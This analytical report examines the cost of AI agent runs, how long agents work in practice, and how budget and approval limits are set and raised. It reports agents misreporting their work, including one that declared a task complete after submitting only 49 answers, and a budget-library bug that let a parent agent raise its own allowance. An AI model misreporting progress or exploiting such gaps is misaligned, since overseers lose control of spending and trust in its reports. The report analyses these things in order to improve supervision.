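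Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same accuracy. Because the newer model's tokens cost more, the total cost fell by a factor of only about three over those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

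Epoch AI's best-known figure, from its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, is a more than tenfold fall in the price per token at a given level of performance between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI has since called that work less than ideal evidence on cost, because it leaves out reasoning models and tasks where longer output has real value, and models may have learned the benchmarks it relied on. It now estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls "very roughly" five to ten times a year. A later Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman, cited in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), puts the average fall at 13 times a year since 2023 across reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks.

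In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among models that were cheaper or better than everything before them.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in the cost of a given score | 90% interval | Data points |
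|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because small gains at the top take a lot of extra computation. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a case where tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as many, so the best available result costs ten times as much. They attribute about half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond to higher spending, and a much smaller share in mathematics and software.

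SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three benchmarks on which a model works as an agent, and its interval includes the possibility that costs didn't fall. The evidence for falling costs is therefore weaker for long runs than for short questions.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall, studying 21,024 posted prices as a statistician building a price index would. Statistical agencies often follow the price of each product over time, but that misses most of the change in AI because companies typically release a better model at about the old price. Zhu instead estimated how price depends on a model's capability, derived from benchmark scores, and tracked the price of a fixed level of capability.

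By this measure, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, compared with about 7% when he followed each model's own price. The central estimate ranged from 29% to 59%, depending on how he handled errors in the capability scores and whether he excluded six benchmarks that models may have seen in training. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when several strong, cheap models appeared. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall.

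Zhu treats the direction of this result as established and its size as uncertain. He also reported a fall in the price per completed task in his first version, but withdrew that finding in the November 2026 version. The token counts behind it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had applied to every earlier month, and every interval around the per-task results includes zero.

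His 40% is only a 1.7-fold fall per year, far less than the fivefold or tenfold falls in the other studies. The gap is partly because he covers all the models on sale, while the others track the cheapest way to reach a given score. He also uses list prices, weighted three parts input to one part output, with no discount for caching. That mix is very different from an agent's, so his index would not reflect a cut in the price of rereading cached text.

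*Razavi-Bench* (2026) gives models 150 questions about analog circuits. The cost of a fully correct answer to any one question has risen, because answers have lengthened faster than token prices have fallen. But the cost of reaching a given score has fallen sharply, because cheap models can now answer questions that only expensive ones could answer before. Nearly two thirds of the questions cost about a cent each to answer reliably. Scoring about 95% on the whole set costs about $8, and reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, costs another $20.

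### Does an agent's hour cost more as its tasks get longer?

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord examined the cost of achieving METR's time horizons in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He defined the hourly cost of an agent as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the hours a person would need to do it. If the horizon and the cost of a run both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost of a run grows faster than the horizon, each new record is less competitive with human labour than the last. Ord compares this to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than practical.

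Ord used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the cost of reaching it. METR's spending totals weren't suitable because it keeps running each model until its performance has clearly levelled off, and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to. On each curve, Ord marked the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he called the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

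At their lowest, the models' hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for the human engineers on the chart. Hourly costs rose steeply towards the limit of each model's ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve levelled off. The last column of the table multiplies Ord's hourly costs by task length.

| Model | Human length of task | Cost per human hour | Cost of one attempt |
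|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | About $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

For GPT-5, a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much to attempt, and the model failed the longer task about half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising and that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing at the same pace.

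Ord acknowledges that his sample was small and that he judged the correlations by eye. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were apparently METR's estimates based on o1, and might be several times too high. A later METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed the same correlation, with a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, though his question calls for it, and newer models have since replaced all the ones he studied.

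In a reply mostly about another of Ord's essays, Epoch AI objects that he looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after, if the fastest price declines continue. Epoch AI adds that the declines may not continue. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, so benchmarks may exaggerate how well they replace the originals, and there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable agent.

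Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more computation relative to what a person would cost for the same job. Only the second reason makes agents less competitive with people. Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for the size of the job, and his figures suggest the second reason. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues do too, since the questions on their benchmarks stayed the same length while the best models became more expensive to run. Both datasets end in 2025.

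A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questions the comparison with wages, arguing that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. That could justify paying more per hour for long tasks, such as a job that a firm couldn't have staffed. It doesn't justify paying an agent more than $120 an hour when a person is available at that rate to do the same work.

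### What the companies claim for their newest models

The latest figures on long runs come from companies that sell such runs. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one long coding benchmark, compared with 40% less on typical work. Anthropic also cut input and output prices by 20% when it released Opus 5.5.

Much of the difference comes from the price of rereading, which fell by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. In the 200-pass example, the bill, including output, drops from about $25 to $12, or 52%, even if both models use the same number of tokens. Price cuts alone can save at most 60%. For a 78% saving, other factors, such as Opus 5.5 taking fewer passes or failing less often, must have cut the remaining cost per solved task by at least 45%. A single benchmark chosen by the seller is weak evidence that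 savings are generally that large.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI claims the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost per task (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The new model's token prices are 20% lower, which explains only a small part of the saving. If the prices of all kinds of tokens fell equally, it must have used less than half as many tokens per task.

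OpenAI also claims that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost. This comparison is less reliable because OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra one step below that. The highest setting can add many tokens without improving the result, as Koussios and colleagues found with Claude Opus 5. Astra's score also covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113. Even so, only a very large distortion could produce a twentyfold difference in cost.

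### When longer tasks get cheaper than people

A person who takes twice as long costs about twice as much. Agents therefore become cheaper relative to people on longer tasks only if doubling a task's length less than doubles the cost of a successful run, including the cost of having someone check it.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, which raises the cost of each success. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from Ord's assumption that an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of work. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and only about 0.1% of ten-hour tasks, so the cost of each success would grow exponentially with task length. The post's update assumes that success rates fall more slowly but still concludes that long tasks become prohibitively expensive. METR's fitted curve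 for Claude Opus 4.5 falls more slowly still, with about 21% success on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon. On that curve, each hour of a successful task of that length costs about 2.4 times as much as an hour of a successful task at the horizon, if failed runs can simply be repeated. Many tasks that fail once will fail again, so the real increase in cost is larger.

Longer tasks also tend to need more tokens per human hour. In AISI's cyber tests, reaching an 80% horizon seven times as long took nearly three times the tokens per human hour. The dollar cost would rise by less if most of the extra tokens were cached. So at any one time, the condition probably fails near the limit of a model's ability, as Ord's curves also suggest.

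If the cost of a fixed task falls by five to ten times a year, an agent that first costs ten times as much as a person for that task will cost the same in 12 to 17 months. Ord's divergence would then be a delay of about a year between when agents can do a task and when it is worth paying them to do it. The delay would be longer if long runs get cheaper more slowly than short questions, and Gundlach and colleagues' interval for software repairs is too wide to rule that out. But Anthropic's figures suggest that long runs are getting cheaper faster than short questions, at least on its own models.

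The forum post argues that human verification, not computation, is the main expense on complex tasks, and the worked example supports this. Suppose the 200-pass run does a job that would take an engineer five hours, or $600 at $120 an hour. The tokens cost about $12 and a half-hour check costs $60. With a 50% success rate, each success costs $144, less than a quarter of the engineer's price. If the check takes two hours, each success costs $504, and most of the saving is gone. Even if the tokens were free, each success would still cost $480.

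## How long agents run in actual use

A run of 200 passes costs about $12 at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, so cost alone wouldn't stop most engineers from letting an agent work for half an hour. Still, most runs end within about a minute. A few now last much longer, and at some companies agents' total working time has grown very fast, largely because people run several agents at once.

### Turn lengths in Claude Code

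Anthropic's February 2026 study timed turns in Claude Code from the moment the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) describes a rebound after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

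Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across several model releases. If better models had caused the growth, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic also reports that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

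Better models could still have caused the smooth rise, because users may take weeks to switch to a new model, Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and it was continually improving the software around the model. Better models explain the staff figures at least as well as growing trust does, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections.

The size of the overhang also depends on how reliable an agent must be before someone will let it work unsupervised. Anthropic compares its turn lengths with METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes of human work, which an agent four times as fast as a person would finish in about seven minutes. That is still nine times the median turn length, but many turns are presumably quick questions or small edits that take less time.

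### Approvals, questions and interruptions

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and that the rate rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Part of this rise is probably a selection effect. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted an unattended agent from the start, and people who distrusted the tool probably stopped using it much earlier.

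The agent also ends many turns itself by stopping to ask something. On highly complex work, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupt it. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops are requests for approval. Users interrupt most often to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in 17% of cases they find the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so it could lengthen turns by training Claude to ask fewer, even if the model's ability and users' trust stayed the same.

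Anthropic also studied about a million tool calls made through its API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, and found that people were less involved in complex work. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude judged whether a human was involved, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates are probably lower.

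### What a longer tail can mean

Growth only in the longest turns doesn't necessarily mean agents work longer on a given job. Suppose ordinary turns end within a few minutes, while delegated turns, in which the user hands over a whole job, last 15 minutes on average. The chance that a delegated turn lasts longer than *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/15).

If 0.5% of all turns are delegated, one turn in a thousand equals one delegated turn in five. The 99.9th percentile is then the length that a fifth of delegated turns exceed, which is 15 × ln 5, or 24 minutes. If the delegated share rises to 2%, one turn in a thousand equals one delegated turn in 20, and the percentile becomes 15 × ln 20, or 45 minutes. It nearly doubles, as it did in Anthropic's data, even though delegated jobs take as long as before and the median hardly changes.

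In this example, people have quadrupled the share of their requests that they delegate. A supervisor would face more unattended jobs, but the jobs would not be longer. The 99.9th percentile can also fall without any existing user changing behavior, if many new users arrive and mostly ask quick questions. This may have happened after mid-January.

Faster models shorten turns, which hides growth in how much work agents do per turn. Anthropic sells a mode of Opus 4.6 that writes 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn could shrink to as little as 18 minutes with no less work done. Sub-agents working in parallel also shorten turns.

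Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides later data, running to late April 2026, from companies whose programmers use Claude Code. The median turn lasted one minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. Jellyfish's formula adds a minute to every turn, so it cannot produce a value below one minute, and its median is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

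Jellyfish's 94 minutes is more than twice Anthropic's figure, but the gap isn't good evidence that long turns doubled in length between February and April. Jellyfish's customers are firms, while Anthropic counted all interactive users, and the two studies define the start and end of a turn differently. Jellyfish's series was also roughly flat over time. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes as people first tried the model, then settled near 90.

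Long turns are rare but account for a substantial part of the total time. In every thousand turns in Jellyfish's data, the ten longest lasted a total of at least five and a half hours, while the shortest 500 lasted a total of at most about eight hours.

Agents spent some of that time waiting. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another that resumed every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output. Testing and other outside systems also slowed many of the runs that did useful work.

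In Jellyfish's data, the longest 0.1% of turns produced no more commits (saved sets of code changes) per minute than the shortest 90%, and at most half as many merged pull requests (changes that the team accepted). Jellyfish considers long turns especially productive because they produced about 20 times as many commits and 11 times as many merged pull requests per turn, but they were also at least 22 times as long on average, going by the published percentiles.

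### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI adds up the run time of all the agents its research staff use and counts every eight hours as one "agent-workday". According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays a day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) says this rise took place between May and October 2026 and that the figures are per calendar day.

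The table shows this alongside the researchers' daily compute use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The March figure comes from the investor Tunguz (2026), the August figures from OpenAI (2026), the September figures from TechRadar, and the October figures from OpenAI's November report.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Agent-workdays |
|---|---|---|---|
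| Late March | $14 | – | – |
| May | – | – | 0.5 per researcher per calendar day |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 | 3.1 per human workday |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | – |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |

The August figure for agent-workdays is per human workday, while the May and October figures are per calendar day. If researchers work five days out of seven, August's 3.1 is about 2.2 per calendar day, so agent work grew about 2.6-fold between August and October, not the 1.8-fold you get by comparing the unconverted figures. May's 0.5 is about 0.7 per workday, which fits OpenAI's statement that its agents' total run time was below its researchers' working time until June.

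OpenAI says its heaviest users are pulling further ahead. The 90th percentile rose from about seven times the median in September to nearly ten times in October, but the ratio was about 12 in mid-August, so it isn't clear that the gap has been widening for long.

OpenAI measured how long agents ran, whether or not the results were any good, although Fortune (2026) reported the August figure as "more than three days of research output" for every day that human researchers work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the total includes agents working in parallel and the sub-agents they start, so it doesn't imply that any one agent worked for three days.

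By October, each researcher's agents were running for a total of about 46 hours a day. That total could come from two agents working almost around the clock or 16 agents each working just under three hours. Much of the work seems to have been done in parallel, since by mid-October over two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and more than 10% ran at least 16. OpenAI's earlier counts of this kind included sub-agents, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. Counted that way, a researcher whose agent splits a job among three sub-agents is running four agents.

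An AI laboratory is an unusual user of agents. Its researchers get new models before anyone else and have time to build their working habits around them. The laboratory also doesn't pay list prices. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed its internal computing costs, but they are probably well below $2,400 a day for the median researcher. Much of the work suits agents, since a laboratory always has training runs to watch and experiments to launch. If OpenAI's count includes time spent waiting, an agent watching a training run can add hours to it while doing very little.

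Free Press Journal reports that agent use grew faster among OpenAI's researchers than in any other part of the company, and that the typical research employee's output rose 124-fold between December and August. AI use appears to be far lower outside OpenAI. Ramp Economics Lab's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which draws on the accounts of American businesses, puts the median firm's AI spending at about $16 per employee in October.

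### Always-on agents and long projects

An agent can stay in service for a long time without doing one long run. An always-on agent keeps stored state and can start work without a new request from a person. Despite the name, it spends most of its time asleep, as Anthropic explains in its guide for developers, and it uses no tokens while it sleeps.

Five components around the model make this possible. An event inbox collects messages that might need action, such as a failed test or a new email. Timers wake the agent at set times. Memory carries information from one run to the next, permissions limit what the agent may do, and an outbox delivers its work to the user.

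When a test fails at night in a codebase that an agent maintains, the testing system writes an event to the agent's inbox, which is usually a database table. A separate program picks up the event, checks that it isn't a duplicate and starts a run. The agent reads its notes and repairs the fault through its usual loop of model calls and tool calls. It then records what it did, messages the engineer and stops until the next event. Anthropic recommends the inbox because, if events called the agent directly, two arriving at once could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

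Suppose a timer also wakes the agent every ten minutes for a 20-second check. It makes 144 checks a day, which take 48 minutes. Over 90 days, it makes nearly 13,000 checks that add up to 72 hours, though each lasts only 20 seconds. If each run starts from short notes instead of the full history, the agent also avoids most of the rereading that makes a single long run expensive.

An agent that wakes up repeatedly for short runs would lower the median run time in a company's statistics, even if it acted for months without a new instruction. Anthropic's study of API traffic may include examples. One of the groups of tool calls that scored highest for autonomy, at 8.0 out of 10, consisted of routine checks on whether systems were working. Anthropic can't link separate API requests into sessions, so it can't tell whether one agent ran for a long time or woke up many times. Jellyfish's agent that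 checked on something every ten minutes did much the same work within one open turn, so it appeared in the data as a very long run.

Long projects don't need very long runs either. One engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days with about 50 workflows, which are scripted jobs that set agents to work. If the workflows had run back to back for all 264 hours, they would have averaged a little over five hours each. They could have been longer if they overlapped, and would have been shorter if there were pauses between them. The number of workflows is also a poor measure of the project's scale, because a workflow can use one agent or many. At the October rate, an OpenAI researcher's agents would accumulate about 63 agent-workdays in 11 days, so it is no longer unusual for one engineer at an AI company to direct a very large amount of agent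 work.

### Does business use stop at the weekend?

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, from Ramp Economics Lab and dated 30 November 2026, concludes that people still direct and supervise most AI use by businesses. Economists at Ramp, which provides company cards and spending software, compared businesses' token use on each day of the week with ordinary card spending. If businesses had many agents working without people, their AI use should be less tied to office hours.

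According to a detailed account of the note reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026), token use was steady through the working week and fell sharply at the weekend. Sunday's share of weekly tokens was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while its share of card transactions was 6.5%. An even spread would give each day 14.3%.

Ramp's comparison can set a limit on round-the-clock work. Suppose a fraction *f* of tokens comes from agents that run evenly all week, and employees generate the rest, with a fraction *h* of their use falling on Sunday. Then

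Sunday's share = (1 − *f*) × *h* + *f*/7

| Sunday's share of employee-driven use (*h*) | Round-the-clock share (*f*), late 2025 | Round-the-clock share (*f*), third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5%, the same as card spending | 42% | 0% |
| 4% | 56% | 22% |
| 0% | 69% | 44% |

Ramp's conclusion depends on the first row, which assumes that employees' AI use drops on Sundays about as much as their company card use. This may overestimate Sunday AI use, since some card payments are automatic and staff travel at weekends. If employee-driven use drops more steeply, agents running around the clock could produce a fifth of all tokens without appearing in Ramp's comparison, though they couldn't produce more than 44%.

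The fall from 9.8% to 6.3% is weaker evidence than the level. It more likely reflects a change in who uses AI than a large drop in the share of round-the-clock agents, since companies were selling more of those agents that year. Early business customers may have included many start-ups whose engineers worked on Sundays, and ordinary offices may have joined later.

Sunday use almost certainly rose even though its share of tokens fell. Sunday's tokens would have increased if total tokens grew by more than 56% over the period. Ramp (2026) reported in July that customers' spending on tokens had risen 20.7-fold since June 2025, and the price per token was falling in 2026.

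The test can miss several kinds of agent. An always-on agent that answers customers' emails will be busiest when customers write, which may be during the working week. An engineer who starts 16 agents on Tuesday morning and looks at the results that evening also adds only to Tuesday's tokens. Ramp's data are therefore better evidence that people start most of the work than that they supervise it. Hourly token use would be a stronger test because it would show runs that continued overnight.

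The data also have gaps. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* (2026) takes its daily token figures from Ramp's token-management product, whose customers lean towards technology firms. Those firms are probably among the likeliest to run agents unattended, which makes the lack of a weekend signal more convincing. But at launch the product connected only to Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Gemini. That list doesn't include SpaceX's Grok Bot, which sells "AI teammates", each with its own permanent cloud computer. Similarweb estimates that Grok Bot's daily users grew from fewer than 100,000 in early September to more than 600,000 by late October.

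Anthropic's traffic also varies over the week. In a June report on economic use, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Code users did less work on back-end architecture, debugging and data storage at weekends, and more on designing AI agents, quantitative trading and games. API traffic showed a similar pattern. People seem to choose agents' tasks according to how they spend their own time.

### Counting agents' tokens

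Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, seem to contradict Ramp's. Agents on its platform overtook people in token use on 6 February 2026. According to Inc. Russia, agents' use then grew 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold, though agents' use dipped in April and July. By August, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens a day on a seven-day average, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, published the comparison.

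OpenRouter sorts each API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, into an agent, human or mixed group. It uses seven signals, including how often the software calls tools, how many messages a conversation contains and how much time passes between requests. These signals should be good at detecting software that runs in a loop, but they don't show whether a person just started the loop and is watching it. A programmer who uses a coding agent all day and approves every edit may well be counted in the agent group. The size of the gap also depends on how OpenRouter treats the mixed group, whose use grew 4.7-fold.

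More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are text the model has already read. That leaves less than 1.1 trillion uncached tokens a day, fewer than the 1.4 trillion that people used in total. Some of the people's tokens were cached too, so the comparison isn't like-for-like, but it shows that rereading accounts for most of the fivefold gap. Inc. Russia cites a call-centre consultancy where earlier conversation made up an even larger share of the input to Claude Code agents in September, at 96%.

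Rereading also makes token totals grow faster than run length. If runs took 2.5 times as many passes and people started as many of them as before, the tokens reread would grow about sixfold without summaries. This could happen even if every run still finished within a few hours. OpenRouter's totals could therefore reflect longer runs, more runs or both.

The two datasets can both be right, because someone who starts an agent on a Tuesday morning and checks it at lunch adds to both OpenRouter's agent traffic and Ramp's weekday peak. Ramp treats cached tokens as a proxy for agent use, and it found in November that their share of Google's token use was less than half their share of its competitors'. Neither dataset gives the length of individual runs. OpenRouter is probably closest to being able to provide it, since it records the time between requests and could measure how long an agent works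 without a pause.

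## Who sets an agent's budget and how it gets raised

An engineer who leaves an agent running unattended all day depends on limits to stop it if it goes wrong. Several parties set those limits, mostly without consulting each other, and most of the limits are easy to raise. The safety case for small budgets assumes that budgets stay roughly where they were set, so how easily a budget can be raised matters as much as its size.

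### Limits from the model to the employer

| Limit | Who sets it | How it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model's developer | The user switches to another model |
| Passes, tokens or dollars in the harness | Whoever starts the run or writes the software | Somebody changes one number |
| Reasoning effort | The vendor, as a default | The user or programmer picks a higher level |
| Subscription allowance | The vendor | The customer waits, buys a larger plan or pays for extra use |
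| Company allowance | The employer | A manager or executive agrees |
| Approval of actions | The user | The user turns on automatic approval |

The context window is the hardest of these limits to raise, but it doesn't cap the total work, because a harness that summarises the history lets the agent continue for as long as somebody pays.

Harness limits usually exist only if somebody asks for them. Anthropic's *CLI reference* for Claude Code lists one option that stops a run after a set number of passes and another that stops it at a dollar amount. Both work only in print mode, in which the program takes one instruction, prints the result and exits. The option that sends a job to the background can't be combined with print mode, so, going by these entries, an engineer who runs a long job that way can't cap it with either option.

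Anthropic also runs agents on its own computers for developers, who can cap the cost of a session, meaning one conversation and the work done in it. According to *Budgets*, an Anthropic guide from July (Avilla, 2026), developers can set a cap only when they create the session. They can raise or lower it as often as they like, but if they remove it, they can't add it back.

A cap on each session also doesn't limit the total spending of an agent that keeps starting new sessions, as always-on agents do in Anthropic's design. If a timer wakes the agent every ten minutes and each session has a cap of $5, the agent could spend up to $720 a day without exceeding the cap. Avilla therefore describes the session cap as an addition to organisation-wide spending limits, not a replacement for them.

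Docker, whose software packages and runs other programs, applies its limit to a whole session so that an agent doesn't get a new allowance with every message. Helper agents share the session's allowance. But the software keeps its count only in working memory, so restarting the server resets the count to zero, even when the agent resumes the same conversation.

Sub-agents make limits harder to enforce. Suppose $10 remains and two sub-agents each plan a call that costs $8. If both check the balance before either records its spending, both find $10 and together they spend $16. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending between 2023 and 2026, mainly from public reports by users of 21 software frameworks. Khan found errors of this kind in 11 entries in his wider catalogue. When he reproduced the error, the program exceeded its cap in all 30 runs, while a version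 that locked the balance during each check never did. Some of the frameworks had no spending cap. Khan looked for cases that had gone wrong, so his count doesn't show how common overspending is.

*Concordat* (2026) presents a software library for running agents. The library avoids double spending by subtracting a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one. It also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The developers fixed both faults in the next release, but limits of this kind still depend on the code that enforces them being correct.

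Raising a model's reasoning effort increases spending without changing any cap. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Extended thinking* describes a setting that let programmers choose the maximum number of tokens a model could use for reasoning. The newer effort setting offers levels instead of a token count. Khan warns that vendors charge for hidden reasoning, which a limit on visible output may not restrain.

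A subscription covers a certain amount of use in each period, but customers who can pay for more can exceed it. The blogger theahura (2026), in *Tokenmaxxing is dead, long live tokenmaxxing*, reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic had both cut the amount of use their subscriptions include. These cuts push heavy users towards paying by the token, which benefits vendors that earn more when agents do more.

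Approval of actions works differently. If a person has to read every edit, the agent can do only as much as they have the patience to read. Experienced Claude Code users remove this limit in over 40% of sessions by approving everything automatically. In *Concordat*, the model can request approval but can't grant it. A function supplied by the application decides, and a programmer could write one that always approves.

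### What happens at a limit

In the simplest case, the harness stops an agent that reaches its limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, the last message from its developer kit then records whether the task succeeded or the run hit a limit, which matters because unfinished work can look finished.

An agent's result can understate its ability if the run stops too soon. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn a language model's abilities into cheap, reusable programs, with a budget of five million tokens per run. Many runs used up the budget. When the researchers let those runs continue, some improved substantially, but most of the programs still did worse than the language model answering directly. Other agents stopped far too early, including one that submitted a file with only 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

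Evaluators have to find out which of these happened, and METR does this by checking the token budget after its runs. But an employer might accept a failure that cost little.

An agent can also pause until somebody raises its limit. In Avilla's example, an agent researches a software market under a deliberately small cap of 10 cents. After 11 tool calls and less than 14 seconds, it has spent 12 cents, overshooting the cap by one call, and the session pauses with its files intact. The developer raises the cap to $5.00, and the agent continues from where it stopped and finishes at $1.83, about 18 times the original cap.

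When a session reaches its cap, Anthropic's system can notify a supervising program, which can decide whether to raise the cap without a person present. The budget still limits spending if the program has a firm rule about raising the cap, but it no longer guarantees that a person looks at the work.

A softer method is to tell the model how much it has left. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown, visible only to the model, that helps it wrap up instead of stopping halfway through an edit. The budget is advisory, and the model sometimes exceeds it. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens (the minimum Anthropic accepts) for a coding task that takes hours, the model may refuse the job or do only part of it.

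The countdown counts each token once, however often the model rereads it. The 200-pass run priced earlier would use 400,000 tokens of the budget, though the model reads about 40 million. If the harness summarises the history and doesn't pass on the remaining budget, the countdown accidentally resets to its full value, because the server has no record of the tokens already used.

### When an extension is worth granting

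A principal who gets a request for more budget should grant it if the gain in the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the result, exceeds the added cost:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *c*

Here *V* is the value of the finished result, *p*₀ is the chance of success if the agent stops now, *p*₁ is the chance with the extension, and *c* is the added cost. Money already spent doesn't appear, because the principal can't recover it either way.

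The cost *c* includes the time somebody spends on the request. An engineer who costs $120 an hour and takes five minutes to decide adds $10, nearly as much as the $12 in tokens for the whole 200-pass run. Setting a generous budget at the start or letting software handle small requests can therefore make sense.

The rule can still lead to a loss. Suppose a result is worth $100 and the agent estimates that it will cost $30. After spending $30, the agent has nothing usable and asks for $60 more. The principal agrees because the result is worth more than $60. After spending $90, the agent asks for another $50, and the principal agrees for the same reason. The agent finishes after spending $140, a total the principal would not have approved at the start.

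The $50 grant was correct because it reduced the principal's loss to $40. Refusing it would have meant losing $90 and getting no result. The mistake was the earlier $60 grant, made when the job needed another $110, which was more than the result was worth. The agent had underestimated the remaining cost.

The rule also becomes easier to satisfy as the agent's record gets worse. The $60 request was worth granting only if the agent had at least a 60% chance of finishing. The $50 request needed only a 50% chance, although the agent had underestimated the job twice by then. A principal who believes the agent's claim of a 90% chance will keep approving $50 requests until the job is finished. If each extension really has a 40% chance of finishing the job, the principal will pay for two and a half extensions on average, or $125 for a result worth $100.

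The principal can prevent this by fixing a cap before the work starts and refusing to exceed it, or by correcting the agent's estimates for its past errors. The table shows several policies applied to the same job.

| Policy | Spent | Result | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant each request that passes the rule | $140 | Finished | −$40 |
| Cap the total at $100, the value of the result | $90 | None | −$90 |
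| Cap the total at $60, twice the first estimate | $30 | None | −$30 |
| Double every estimate, then apply the rule | $30 | None | −$30 |

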